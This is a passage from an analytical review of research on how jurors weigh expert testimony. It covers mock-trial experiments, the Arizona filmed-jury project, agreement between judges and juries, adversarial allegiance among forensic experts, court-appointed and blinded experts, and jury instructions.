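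However, the lawyers attacked only the weak expert's methods. This limits what Salerno and colleagues can conclude when they say that the cross-examination made jurors sensitive without making them skeptical of both experts, because nobody tried to make jurors skeptical of the stronger study. In a real trial, the opposing lawyer would probably have tried, perhaps by arguing that results from rats may not apply to people.

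Lawyers may not be selective about which studies they attack. Kovera and two colleagues gave lawyers the harassment expert's planned testimony and asked how they would respond. Whatever the study's quality, 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude the expert. They rarely planned to raise design flaws during cross-examination, and they questioned the sound study's design as often as the designs of the flawed ones. Salerno and colleagues say trial guides often advise lawyers to stay away from an expert's science unless they know it as well as the expert does. So the kind of cross-examination that worked best in the experiment may be uncommon in court.

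### Credentials as an argument among jurors

Salerno and colleagues filmed the deliberations and sorted 3,959 comments, of which 1,642 were about the experts. Of the comments about the experts, 80% concerned the content of the testimony, such as the doses given to the rats, and 14% concerned cues. Of the cue comments, 71 were about credentials, 66 about how often an expert testified for one side, and 31 about pay. Only 30 were about an expert's personality or manner of speaking, less than 2% of all comments about the experts.

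This does not fit well with the view that jurors judge experts by tone and titles. But the researchers had given the experts similar credentials and fees, so jurors had little reason to argue about them. Jurors also may not notice that a steady voice has swayed them, or may prefer to give other jurors a more respectable reason.

Thirteen of the 32 juries unanimously reached the verdict that the stronger study supported. About a fifth of all the juries ran out of time, so roughly 13 must have agreed on the wrong verdict. That is hard to reconcile with the students' individual scores after deliberation, which averaged about 17 out of 22. Both figures can be right only if many students privately disagreed with the verdict their jury had just reached, or if those who were wrong had hardly any confidence in their answer.

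More surprisingly, juries that devoted a larger share of their comments to cues were more likely to reach the accurate verdict, even though such talk should have distracted them from the science. In the researchers' model, a 10-point increase in that share, say from 10% to 20%, multiplied the odds of an accurate verdict by about 1.9. The evidence is weak, with a p-value of .048 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.98 (a tiny decrease in the odds) to 3.5.

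The pattern was clearer when the researchers looked at who made the comments. In juries that had heard about the weak study's flaws, cue comments from jurors who already favored the stronger expert before deliberation were associated with an accurate verdict (an odds ratio of 6.0, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.7 to 13). Comments from jurors who favored the weaker expert showed no clear relationship with accuracy (1.15, with an interval of 0.6 to 2.2). In juries that had heard only about credentials, pay and past testimony, cue comments were not reliably related to accuracy, whoever made them.

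Persuasion research usually treats cues as a poor substitute for content, which seems right for a juror deciding alone. The experts' credentials and pay were unrelated to which study was better, so a juror who relied on them was guessing. But a jury has to agree, and some jurors may never see why a control group matters. If a juror who understands the problem also mentions that the same expert keeps testifying for companies, those jurors have a reason they can follow. The cue then helps spread a judgment that another juror reached from the evidence.

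Cues don't inherently favor the side with better science. In this experiment, jurors who favored the weaker expert became less persuasive as they talked more about cues, possibly because they had fewer good points about the studies to go with them. But if a mistaken juror were persuasive, or if cross-examination had missed the flaw, talking about cues could help the wrong side win.

The explanation based on persuasiveness is also less certain than the odds ratio suggests. Jurors rated each other's persuasiveness after deliberation, when they already knew which side had won. Coders noted which side's expert each comment was about, but the researchers did not assess whether that expert was the strong or the weak one, or whether the comment was favorable. A remark about pay might therefore have been an attack on the weak expert or a defense of the strong one. Each jury produced only one verdict,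 so the result for juries that heard about the flaws rests on 16 juries, however many comments their members made. Since jurors chose what to say, something else about those juries, such as one unusually capable member, could have produced both the comments about cues and the accurate verdict.

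## Evidence from real jurors and real trials

The students who judged the PCB case knew that their verdict would not affect a real sick worker. Researchers can't easily find out whether jurors treat experts differently when the case is real, because juries deliberate in private and American juries give no reasons for their verdicts. In the first major study of American juries, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel of the University of Chicago recorded several civil deliberations. Someone then played a tape at a judicial conference, and the uproar led to a law against recording federal juries, even for research (Diamond, 2006, *Beyond Fantasy and Nightmare*).

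Court records are easier to get, but they don't show whether an expert stammered. Valez and colleagues wrote in The Jury Expert that they knew of no study that had used such records to examine how expert testimony affects jury decisions.

### The Arizona jury project

In 1998 the Arizona Supreme Court let researchers film civil juries in Tucson to evaluate a new rule that allowed jurors to discuss the evidence before the trial ended. Shari Diamond, Neil Vidmar, Mary Rose and their colleagues collected film or transcripts of 50 trials and filmed the jurors' conversations and deliberations. Arizona also lets jurors submit written questions for witnesses, so the researchers could see what jurors wanted to know while an expert was still testifying.

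In 43 of the trials, a total of 122 experts appeared in person, including physicians, engineers and financial analysts. *Juror Questions During Trial* (Diamond, Rose and colleagues, 2006) reports that jurors submitted 829 questions, 257 of them for experts. Only 15 of the questions for experts, or 5.8%, concerned the expert's credentials or experience. Hans adds that a third were about causation, such as whether something other than the accident could explain an injury.

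Many of the jurors' questions were ones a good cross-examiner might ask. One juror asked an engineer how anyone could be sure that a man had hit his shoulder in a crash without knowing his weight or how he was sitting. Another asked what test had established a migraine, apart from the patient's "say so". A third asked a psychologist what "reasonable psychological probability" meant.

Across all witnesses, 42% of the questions were attempts at cross-checking, the researchers' term for comparing a claim with another source. Jurors asked for photographs, safety codes and the weight of a machine that had fallen on someone. They trusted X-rays and MRI scans more than tests of how far a patient could move, which are easier to fake. This distinction suggests that they were not simply deferring to doctors.

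The deliberations gave a similar impression. In a passage that Hans quotes, Diamond writes that jurors considered credentials but were "actively engaged with the content". Jurors who understood the evidence best helped the others and tended to have the most influence. In their mock trial with DNA evidence, Hans and her collaborators found that jurors with less formal education understood less before deliberation and gained the most from it. In *The "Kettleful of Law" in Real Jury Deliberations* (2012), Diamond, Murphy and Rose also used the Arizona films to challenge the common belief that jurors either ignore the judge's legal instructions or hopelessly misunderstand them.

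### What the questions leave out

Diamond and her colleagues conclude that the questions fit central processing better than peripheral. This is a fair reading, but written questions are a poor way to detect the influence of cues. Experts normally begin by describing their background, as the researchers point out, so jurors have little left to ask about it. Jurors also have no reason to ask about a tone of voice they can hear. The 5.8% figure is therefore some evidence about credentials but almost none about demeanor.

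Diamond and colleagues also wrote that the clearest sign of peripheral processing would be jurors who asked experts nothing, or asked only about credentials. Jurors asked no questions of 52.5% of the experts. Some of those experts may have been clear, or may have testified about the extent of an injury when the main dispute was over who caused the accident. But jurors who simply accepted what an expert told them would also have stayed silent. The researchers also caution that a question about content doesn't prove that the answer decided the case.

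The trials may also have been easier than the ones that worry critics of juries. Over 95% of jurors agreed to take part, but lawyers and litigants were more reluctant, and the researchers obtained only 22% of the eligible trials. They excluded trials expected to last more than 12 days. Just over half of the 50 cases were about motor vehicles, four were about medical malpractice, and the median award was $25,500. Many of the physicians were the plaintiffs' own doctors. Most of these jurors probably heard nothing as difficult as the dispute over whether PCBs cause cancer.

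Jurors knew about the cameras and may have avoided remarks about an expert's looks or accent. The researchers think such self-censorship is unlikely, because the films include conversations jurors presumably wouldn't have wanted anyone at the trial to hear. Other researchers can't check, because the project's terms allow only the team to see the films, according to ABA Journal's *A Peek into the Jury Room*.

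### When judge and jury agree

Another kind of study covers far more trials and doesn't need access to the jury room. Researchers ask the judge in a jury trial what verdict they would have given, then compare it with the jury's. Kalven and Zeisel reported in 1966 that judge and jury agreed in 78% of both criminal and civil trials. Theodore Eisenberg, Hans and several colleagues partly repeated the study with newer criminal cases in 2005 and again found substantial agreement.

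Juror confusion doesn't seem to explain the disagreements either. Hans reports that most arose in cases where the evidence could justify either verdict. In most of the criminal disagreements, the jury acquitted where the judge would have convicted, so juries seem to demand more proof. In civil cases, juries didn't clearly favor either side. The strength of the evidence predicted verdicts better than any other factor the researchers measured.

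Defenders of the jury also point to complex cases. If juries disagreed with judges because they couldn't follow the evidence, they should disagree more often when the evidence is harder. Kalven and Zeisel, Eisenberg and his colleagues, and a 1994 study by Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod all found about as much disagreement in simple cases as in complex ones.

Judges and juries would sometimes agree even if they ignored the evidence. Plaintiffs won 65% of the Arizona cases. If a judge and a jury each picked the plaintiff at random 65% of the time, they would agree in 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of cases. The observed 78% is well above that, so judges and juries must be responding to many of the same things. But those things could include cues such as an expert's smooth manner, because the judge and the jury watched the same witnesses. If a smooth expert with a bad method persuaded both, the case would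 still count as an agreement.

Even if judges were usually right, 78% agreement would be consistent with a wide range of jury accuracy. Suppose judges would decide 90 out of 100 cases correctly. Juries would be right in 88 cases if all ten of the judges' mistakes fell among the 22 disagreements (78 + 10), but in only 68 if all ten fell among the 78 agreements (78 − 10).

No one knows how often judges are right about expert evidence. Hans cites a study in which only 7.35% of federal judges had majored in science or technology, and others in which judges relied on many of the same mental shortcuts as everyone else. Hans and Saks (2018) warn in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* that judges may not effectively distinguish sound expert testimony from unsound. Kovera and McAuliff found that judges were about as willing to admit flawed versions of a harassment expert's research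 as the sound version.

The finding about complex cases has the same weakness. If difficult science pushes judges and jurors toward the same cues, both could do worse in complex cases without disagreeing more often. The finding that verdicts follow the strength of the evidence is also less reassuring because the researchers measured strength by asking the judge or the jurors. A confident expert could make weak evidence seem strong to both.

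Agreement between judges and juries is better evidence on the narrower question of whether replacing juries with judges would change verdicts. High agreement suggests that most would stay the same. Hans argues that the judge is the right comparison because someone has to decide the case, and the realistic alternative to a jury is a judge. But high agreement gives little reason to think that judges would be better than juries at resisting a persuasive but mistaken expert.

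### Thirteen complex trials

The law professor Richard Lempert tried to assess verdicts more directly in a 1993 review, which Hans describes. He collected 13 jury trials that were complex because of their length or subject and that scholars or journalists had already examined closely. They included disputes over polluted groundwater, junk bonds, asbestos and trade secrets. Lempert considered 11 of the verdicts highly or moderately defensible and two hard to defend.

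In the trade secrets case, the chemistry seemed to mystify the jurors, yet Lempert thought all but one of them favored a sensible verdict. They didn't need a chemist's understanding to decide fairly who had wronged whom. Mock trials can exaggerate how much this kind of confusion affects verdicts, since researchers often build the whole case around the scientific question they want to test.

Lempert attributed the problems in the weaker verdicts partly to lawyers and judges. In the asbestos case, several plaintiffs had asbestosis, a lung disease, of varying severity. Their expert testified that the disease was progressive, and the defense called no witness to explain that its course varies. The jury awarded damages as if every plaintiff would become as ill as the sickest one. In the groundwater case, the jurors asked the judge what a question on the verdict form meant and got a confusing answer.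 They misread the question and gave inconsistent answers, and a court overturned the verdict.

The asbestos jurors seem to have faithfully followed the content of the testimony, which was incomplete. An expert with a dull voice and modest credentials might have misled them just as badly, so correcting only for cues like these wouldn't have helped.

Lempert's review is useful mainly because it looks at the verdicts themselves. But "defensible" is a lower standard than "correct", and in a close case a jury can reach a defensible verdict because it liked one expert more. The ratings are also one scholar's judgments of 13 unusual trials, so 11 out of 13 isn't an estimate of how often juries get complex cases right.

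### What jurors say persuaded them

For *Jurors' Evaluations of Expert Testimony* (2003), Sanja Kutnjak Ivković and Hans interviewed 55 jurors from seven civil trials. The jurors said they judged both the expert and the testimony, which contradicts the common criticism that jurors rely mostly on the expert's personal qualities. In *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge*, Champagne, Shuman and Whitaker reported that the judges, jurors, lawyers and experts they surveyed most wanted experts to have knowledge and expertise. In *Expert Prevalence, Persuasion and Price* (2016), Jurs also studied what trial participants think makes experts effective and concluded that some common beliefs about this are misguided.

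Other jurors have openly said that an expert's manner mattered. *Jurors' perceptions of forensic science expert witnesses* (McCarthy Wilcox and NicDaeid, 2018) studied jurors from nine homicide trials in Maine. Twenty-nine returned a questionnaire, and 22 of them also gave telephone interviews. The jurors judged an expert's credibility by academic qualifications, confidence in answering questions, demeanor and whether the expert was a government employee. They also said that experts who told a clear story and used visual aids helped them understand the evidence.

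Twenty-five of the jurors ranked six qualifications by importance. Sixty percent ranked years of experience first or second, and 56% ranked university education that high. Only one juror did the same for working in an accredited laboratory, although accreditation means an outside body has checked how the laboratory works. Koehler and colleagues found a similar preference for experience over scientific testing in their filmed trial.

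The Maine sample is small and may be unusual. Nine juries of 12 would make 108 jurors, and alternates also received the questionnaire, so only about a quarter replied. All the experts the researcher observed had testified for the prosecution. Still, the respondents had decided murder cases, and they named two of the cues that the mock-trial researchers had been testing.

McCarthy Wilcox and NicDaeid cite earlier studies with similar findings, in which real jurors gave more weight to experts who avoided technical language and offered firm opinions. Jurors in those studies also consistently ranked professional experience above impartiality and academic education. Judges in a 1994 survey likewise ranked experience first and education second. If judges and jurors share this preference for experience, it could explain some of their agreement on verdicts.

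### Why jurors may not notice demeanor

It is hard for jurors to know, and therefore to report, how an expert's manner affected them, because each juror saw the expert testify only once. A juror who found a calm toxicologist convincing can't tell how convincing the same words would have been from a nervous one. Researchers can make that comparison in a mock trial.

Demeanor may also affect jurors indirectly, by shaping their other judgments of the expert. Cramer and his colleagues' sentencing results left this possibility open. A juror who thinks an expert is knowledgeable because of the expert's steady voice will sincerely tell an interviewer that the expert knew the subject. Knowledge could therefore appear in an interview study as the main reason jurors trust experts, even if delivery had created much of the impression of knowledge.

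Memory is another problem. Diamond notes that jurors are focused on deciding the case rather than observing the process, and may struggle even to say when they first voted. In Maine, the questionnaires went out at least 30 days after the verdict.

These errors can also exaggerate the influence of demeanor. A juror persuaded by a DNA match may later remember the scientist as confident, and mention this because the interviewer asked about the scientist. An experiment with 553 mock jurors tested the common claim that experience matters more than training. Both made a forensic expert more credible, but experience had only a slightly larger effect, so jurors' rankings may overstate the difference.

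### Comparing courtrooms and laboratories

Mock trials make jurors look worse than they are if a real trial's length, the other side's case or deliberation corrects mistakes people make after reading a 15-minute transcript.

Only mock trials let researchers vary an expert's demeanor and decide in advance which side should win. Courts can vary a procedure between juries, as Arizona did when it let some juries discuss the evidence before deliberations, but no court would randomly assign nervous or confident experts to the parties. Researchers have occasionally had mock jurors sit through an actual trial. Those jurors see the real witnesses and the full proceedings, but their verdict has no effect, and researchers still don't know which verdict is correct.

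Hearing experts from both sides may help jurors less than defenders of real trials hope. In a laboratory study with both easy and difficult problems, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009, *Competition in the Courtroom*) found that hearing from competing experts did not by itself enable less sophisticated people to decide as well as more sophisticated people. This fits the finding that opposing experts tend to make mock jurors doubt both good and bad science.

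Much of the apparent conflict between the two kinds of research comes from measuring different things. The Arizona films show that jurors pay attention to what experts say, while McAuliff and Duckworth tested whether people can judge the quality of the evidence. Their mock jurors also paid attention, but often didn't see why the details they remembered were flaws. An Arizona juror could ask five sensible questions about causation and still miss the same kind of flaw.

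In the mock trials, an expert's manner often changed how jurors rated the expert but did not reliably change the sentence. This is compatible with the finding that real verdicts mostly follow the strength of the evidence, although the measure of strength is imperfect. Both real and mock jurors are more impressed by an examiner's experience than by outside checks on the examiner's work.

The evidence conflicts on what jurors do when testimony becomes difficult. The 1996 PCB experiment by Cooper and colleagues suggests that they fall back on credentials. The Arizona jurors instead asked what a term meant or how the expert knew. They could do this because Arizona allowed questions, while the mock jurors in 1996 had to work with whatever they had understood. In an experiment by Salerno and her colleagues, mock jurors who deliberated over PCBs also talked far more about content than about cues.

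The field evidence is stronger on how jurors behave in ordinary cases, because it comes from 50 real juries rather than a handful of votes in one experiment, but it can't establish how they behave in the hardest cases. Only four of the Arizona trials were about medical malpractice, too few for a useful comparison with the car accident trials, and nobody has filmed real juries deciding many cases like the PCB dispute.

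## Experiments on neutral and blinded experts

The Arizona jurors often asked experts how they knew something, but they could not find out whether an expert would have reached the same opinion if hired by the other side. Experts' opinions tend to shift toward the side that hired them, a bias psychologists call adversarial allegiance. To prevent this, reformers have mainly proposed that judges appoint neutral experts or that lawyers hire experts through an intermediary who hides which side is asking.

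### How much the hiring side matters

Experts usually agree with the side that calls them, but this doesn't prove that hiring changes their opinions. *Scientists as Experts Serving the Court* (Rubinfeld and Cecil, 2018) points out that a party that dislikes one expert's opinion can hire another, and usually neither the opponent nor the jury learns about the first.

To rule out this kind of selection, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues randomly assigned experts to sides in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training on two tools for judging how dangerous an offender is. In exchange, the experts agreed to return for paid work scoring case files.

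Of the 118 who trained, 108 returned about three weeks later. A lawyer spoke to them for 15 minutes, telling half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defense. The experts then scored the same three sex offenders, whose files came from real cases. They believed their scores would help decide whether the state could keep these men confined after their sentences. Only four guessed the job was a sham.

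One of the tools, the PCL-R, is a checklist of psychopathic traits with scores from 0 to 40. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defense. At its largest, the difference between the two groups was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score an offender higher than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if hiring made no difference.

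The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defense expert, as a trial might. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs, while Boccaccini says normal variation would produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because experts on the same side also disagreed. If three points equal 0.85 standard deviations, one standard deviation is about 3.5 points, and two experts without any allegiance would differ by more than six points in that direction about 11% of the time. An increase from 11% to 29% is still large for the effect of a 15-minute conversation.

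The effect was smaller on the second tool, the Static-99, which is more standardized. The experts' experience, specialty and attitudes toward sex offenders did not predict their scores. Murrie says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not every expert showed bias. But the experts were poor judges of who did. When the researchers sent them the results, those in public jobs suspected private practitioners, older experts suspected younger ones, and newcomers suspected experienced colleagues.

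The gap is also large in real cases. *The Use of Psychopathy Assessments in Canadian Case Law* (Larsen, Ades and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,315 Canadian cases from 1980 to 2023. Prosecution experts scored defendants 1.08 standard deviations higher on the PCL-R than defense experts did. When experts from both sides scored the same defendant, their agreement was only .079, where 1 is perfect agreement. These figures combine the effects of allegiance and selection, since lawyers may have called only the experts whose scores helped them.

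Experts also choose which side they will work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. Most would work for either side, but 18 would work only for the defense, and none would work only for the prosecution. Those 18 opposed the death penalty more strongly than the psychologists who would work for either side.

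Asking experts to reason more carefully may not solve the problem. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, had 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany assess a child's allegation of sexual abuse. Participants worked for the defense, the alleged victim's side or the court. Half used a structured method, checking each piece of evidence against several rival explanations.

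Which side hired the participants did not affect how credible they found the allegation, but those working for the defense emphasized evidence against it more than those working for the alleged victim's side. The structured method did not reduce this difference. The researchers recruited fewer than the 206 people they had hoped for, so they could have missed a modest benefit, but earlier experiments that asked people to consider alternative explanations had also found little or no benefit. Keeping experts from knowing or depending on a client may therefore work better than asking them to ignore the client.

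### Experts whom judges appoint

Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge can appoint an expert with or without a request from a party. The expert must tell both sides about any findings, and both can question the expert before and during the trial. In most civil cases the parties pay the expert's fee, in shares the judge sets. The parties can still call their own experts, and the judge decides whether to let the jury know that the court appointed this one.

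Judges rarely use this power. For *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993), Cecil and Willging sent a questionnaire to all 537 active federal trial judges, and 431 replied. Only 86, or 20%, had ever appointed an expert, and just over half of those had done so only once. But 87% of those who answered a second question thought such experts could help in at least some cases.

Two decades later, *Utilization of Rules 614 and 706 in Fact-Finding* (Jurs, 2013) surveyed 118 state judges in Iowa, Nebraska and North Dakota and found that 22% had appointed an expert at least once. Both surveys also asked why judges so seldom appoint experts.

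| Reason for not appointing experts | Federal judges (81 interviewed) | State judges (118 surveyed) |
|---|---|---|
| Few cases need one | 62% | 58% |
| Respect for the adversarial system | 48% | 77% |
| Neutral experts are hard to find | 17% | not listed |
| Paying the expert is difficult | 17% | not listed |
| Judges see the need too late | 16% | not listed |
| Judges don't know the procedure | 14% | 31% |
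| The parties' experts are enough | not reported | 53% |

Concern for the adversarial system seems to have grown, but the state judges picked reasons from a list, which makes any reason easier to choose than when judges answer in their own words, as the federal judges did. Several state judges wrote in cost as a reason. Some federal judges doubted that neutral experts exist, and one said that "to appoint an expert is to decide the case".

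The outcomes give some support to that remark. Cecil and Willging asked judges whether the disputed issue had come out the way the appointed expert advised, and 51 of 58 said yes, including in seven jury trials. In one large case, a court-appointed doctor examined many workers who blamed their working conditions for their injuries, and the jury followed the doctor's finding for every worker, whether it favored the worker or not. In a series of asbestos trials, juries agreed with the court's expert in 13 of 16 cases.

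The official notes to the rule warn that appointed experts acquire an "aura of infallibility". But agreement between the expert and the verdict is weak evidence of such an aura. Judges tended to appoint experts when the parties' own experts contradicted each other completely or when one side had no credible expert, so almost any additional expert could have settled the matter. The appointed experts may also have been right, in which case juries should have agreed with them.

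### Neutral experts in mock trials

*Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts* (Brekke, Enko and colleagues, 1991) tested whether people give a neutral expert extra weight. The researchers showed 686 registered voters a filmed reenactment of a rape trial. Depending on the version, an expert testified about a polygraph test or about rape trauma syndrome, a pattern of reactions to rape. The expert appeared either for one of the parties or as a neutral witness, and the testimony was either one-sided or balanced. Another group saw no expert. Afterwards, 540 of the voters deliberated and the other 146 served as alternates.

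Voters gave the neutral expert no more weight than the party's expert. They also found the trial just as fair and the judge just as competent when the expert was neutral, which suggests that jurors won't resent judges for appointing a neutral expert.

Brekke and colleagues also found that the content of the testimony influenced deliberating jurors less when the expert was neutral. This is a bad sign for a remedy meant to help jurors judge evidence. Jurors ought to notice when an expert mentions only one side of a question, and they may have paid less attention to this because they assumed that a neutral expert would be balanced. But whether testimony is balanced doesn't determine whether it is correct. The researchers did not vary whether the expert's opinion was correct, so they couldn't test whether neutrality made a mistaken expert more persuasive.

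Other mock trials have had mixed results. In one on eyewitness evidence, a court-appointed expert made jurors more skeptical of the eyewitness but no better at telling strong eyewitness evidence from weak. In a Canadian experiment, students understood scientific evidence somewhat better when a court-appointed expert presented it, though they still paid a lot of attention to the expert's manner.

Cooper and Hall (2000), in *Reaction of mock jurors to testimony of a court appointed expert*, found much more deference to a neutral expert. Their mock jurors heard a lawsuit over a car accident injury, with a medical expert for each side. In some versions, a third medical expert, appointed by the court, sided with either the injured person or the defendant. The defendant was either an individual or a corporation. The mock jurors agreed with the court's expert except when that expert favored a corporation.

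When the defendant was an individual, people followed the court's expert whichever side the expert took. The two opposite opinions about the injury could not both be right, so people probably would have followed a mistaken neutral expert too. But Cooper and Hall varied only which side the expert took, not how well the evidence supported the opinion, so we can't tell from their experiment whether people would have resisted a neutral expert who made an obvious error.

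The exception for corporations shows that deference has limits, but it isn't reassuring, because people may have distrusted the company or thought it could easily afford to pay. Neither would be a medical reason to reject the expert's opinion.

The difference between the two experiments may come from the number of experts. In the car accident case, the court's expert broke a tie, giving one side a two-to-one majority. A third expert hired by one of the parties might have had a similar effect, and without that comparison we can't tell how much of the influence came from neutrality. In the rape trial, the researchers compared a neutral expert with a party's expert more directly, and neutrality added no weight. The judges in the federal survey often appointed experts to break a tie, which could explain why the outcomes matched the experts' advice so often.

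### Hiding the client from the expert

Robertson (2010), in *Blind Expertise*, argued that court appointment raises concerns about accuracy and has never caught on in American courts, and proposed a remedy that a party can use without the judge's involvement. Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts*, a guide for lawyers based on Robertson's research, describes the steps:

1. The lawyer tells an intermediary what kind of expert the case needs and provides a file of the facts.
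2. The intermediary finds a qualified expert who is willing to testify for either side.
3. The expert reviews the file without knowing who the client is and writes a report.
4. The intermediary gives the report to the lawyer, who decides whether to use it.
5. If the lawyer uses it, the expert prepares for the trial in the usual way and explains the blinding to the jury.

A blinded expert writes down the main opinion before learning which side asked for it. But the lawyer still assembles the file, and a slanted file could reveal the client or mislead the expert.

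The lawyer can also hide an unfavorable report and hire an ordinary expert instead. If lawyers could consult one blinded expert after another, blinding would be almost worthless. If each expert has a 20% chance of supporting a bad case, the chance that at least one of five will support it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The intermediary therefore allows only one blinded expert per case and confirms this in a sworn statement. Robertson (2014), in *The problem of biased experts, and blinding as a solution*, treats consulting several experts to find a favorable one, or "expert mining", as part of the wider problem of biased experts.

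Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, tested whether jurors find blinded experts more persuasive. A national sample of 275 mock jurors watched an online video of a staged medical malpractice trial with two medical experts. The researchers randomly chose whether the patient's expert, the doctor's expert or neither was blinded, and also varied whether the judge gave a special instruction explaining blinding.

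People found blinded experts significantly more credible. When neither expert was blinded, 46% found the doctor negligent. Blinding an expert roughly doubled the odds of a verdict for that expert's side. From a baseline of 46%, about 63% would find negligence if the patient's expert was blinded, and about 30% if the doctor's expert was. Blinding also raised or lowered damages by more than $100,000, depending on which side's expert was blinded. The researchers suggest that people who were unsure about the verdict had been awarding less as a compromise, and that a blinded expert made them more certain. They concluded that blinding could be worthwhile for a party even without a special instruction from the judge.

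The researchers wrote the case so that the doctor was negligent, so the experiment also provides evidence about accuracy. Blinding the patient's expert led more people to the right verdict, but blinding the doctor's expert led more people to the wrong one. The odds suggest that the label helped the mistaken side about as much as the correct one, and so did not make people better at telling which expert was right.

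*Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* (2016) describes two follow-up studies. In the first, mock juries deliberated over a civil case. Jurors again found blinded experts more credible, and blinding substantially affected the discussion, but jurors also talked a lot about other facts of the case and argued from conflicting cultural values. In the second, people judged a criminal case without deliberating. A blinded defense expert made a not-guilty verdict more likely, but a blinded prosecution expert had no similar effect on convictions.

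The burden of proof might explain this difference, since the defense needs only to raise a reasonable doubt. Defense experts may also face more suspicion. Pacific Standard mentions research by Murrie and Boccaccini suggesting that jurors in sexual predator cases doubt the defense's experts more than the state's. If people already see the prosecution's expert as impartial, telling them that the expert was blinded gives them little new information.

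### When the neutral expert is wrong

Blinding and court appointment replace one cue with another. Neutrality doesn't help jurors follow a toxicologist's reasoning, but it may make them feel safe accepting the conclusion. One federal court feared that an appointed expert could "transform a trial by jury into a trial by witness". Keith Findley, a law professor quoted in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Is an adversarial justice system compatible with good science?*, warns that it is dangerous to assume a court-appointed expert will be truly neutral or scientifically right.

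The label "independent" can also be misleading. Robertson and Yokum describe a study of asbestos lawsuits in which the plaintiffs' radiologists had reported abnormalities 95.9% of the time, while a panel of "independent" radiologists commissioned by the defendants' lawyers reported them 4.5% of the time. A juror told only that the panel was "independent" could easily have concluded that only the plaintiffs' radiologists were biased.

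Supporters of blinding can reply that a real blinded expert is less likely to be wrong. In the malpractice experiment, the researchers attached the label at random, so a blinded expert was as likely to support the negligent doctor as the injured patient. In practice, an expert who doesn't know who is paying should support bad cases less often. The invented figures below show how this could make the label useful. They assume that 100 parties each consult one expert and that half have a good case. An ordinary expert supports the client 90% of the time, whatever the merits, while a blinded expert reaches the right opinion 80% of the time.

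| Invented figures | Supports a good case | Supports a bad case | Favorable opinions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expert | 45 | 45 | 50% |
| Blinded expert | 40 | 10 | 80% |

Jurors would be right to trust the blinded experts more, even though the lawyers have hidden all the unfavorable reports. In that sense the label is a better cue than a steady voice or an impressive title, because blinding removes a known cause of error. But jurors can't use the label to identify the 10 bad cases among the 50, and in those cases it makes the wrong opinion more convincing.

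The benefit also depends on who uses blinding. If 80 of the 100 parties had bad cases, blinded experts would correctly support 16 good cases and wrongly support 16 bad ones, so only half of the favorable reports would be right. The Civil Jury Project tells lawyers that blinding carries little risk because they can withhold an unfavorable opinion, and that a blinded expert is worth about $175,000 in a half-million-dollar case. This gives lawyers with weak cases a reason to try blinding too.

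No experiment has measured how often blinded experts are right in practice. Murrie and his colleagues showed that experts hired by opposing sides give different scores, but they had no correct scores to check them against. Hiding the client's identity also doesn't correct errors that experts on both sides share. A bite-mark examiner who trusts an untested method will make the same mistake for either client, and the jury may give that mistake more weight after hearing that the examiner was blinded.

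Court appointment has a further weakness because the judge can choose only from experts willing to do the work. In Neal's survey, psychologists who strongly opposed the death penalty were more likely to refuse all death penalty cases, including requests from the court. A judge who appoints a psychologist in one may therefore be choosing from a group that supports the penalty more than the profession as a whole does.

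Someone with the knowledge to challenge a neutral expert is therefore still useful. Both remedies let the other side call its own expert and cross-examine, but the federal judges who described trials with appointed experts gave no sign that the questioning had been rigorous. Gertner and Sanders (2018), in *Alternatives to Traditional Adversary Methods of Presenting Scientific Expertise*, recommend concurrent testimony, in which experts appear together and can answer one another directly. This could help jurors see exactly where the experts disagree, but Gertner and Sanders offer it as a promising reform, not as one proven in jury experiments.

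## Experiments on instructions and juror training

Judges rarely appoint experts, but they instruct every jury, and a few more minutes of instructions would barely lengthen a trial. If better instructions helped jurors recognize weak expert evidence, courts could adopt them more easily than any change in how lawyers find experts.

The usual instructions on expert testimony are general. One example is the Ninth Circuit's *2.14 [Expert] Opinion Testimony*, the 2026 model for civil trials in federal courts in the western United States. The judge explains that the witness may give opinions because of specialized knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The judge then tells jurors to treat these opinions like any other testimony, which they may accept or reject, and to weigh them by considering the witness's background, the reasons for the opinion and the other evidence.

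The general jury instructions on witnesses cover demeanor. The Ninth Circuit's *1.14 Credibility of Witnesses* lists "the witness's manner while testifying" among the things jurors may take into account. In California criminal trials, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 332. Expert Witness Testimony* (2023) has judges tell jurors to apply the general instructions on believability to experts too. According to Wisner Baum's *Johnson trial jury instructions*, the judge in a lawsuit that blamed the weed killer Roundup for cancer told jurors to consider how each witness looked, acted and spoke while testifying. So a juror who gives weight to an expert's doctorate or steady voice may be following the judge's instructions.

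Some instructions rely less on cues. California's civil version, *CACI No. 219. Expert Witness Testimony* (2025), mentions the expert's training and experience, the facts behind the opinion and the reasons for it, but not manner. The Ninth Circuit's *3.15 Dual Role Testimony* includes an optional sentence warning jurors not to give a witness "undue deference" because of expertise. But neither the Ninth Circuit's civil instruction on experts nor California's explains how to tell a good reason from a bad one, or gives jurors a list of factors like the one the Supreme Court gave judges in *Daubert*.

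### Warnings about forensic evidence

Few experiments have tested instructions about expert evidence, and their results conflict. In *Educating Jurors about Forensic Evidence*, Eastwood and Caldwell (2015) studied 155 mock jurors in a case with invalid testimony about hair comparison. Jurors acquitted more often when a defense expert countered the testimony, but hearing instructions from the judge instead had no effect on verdicts.

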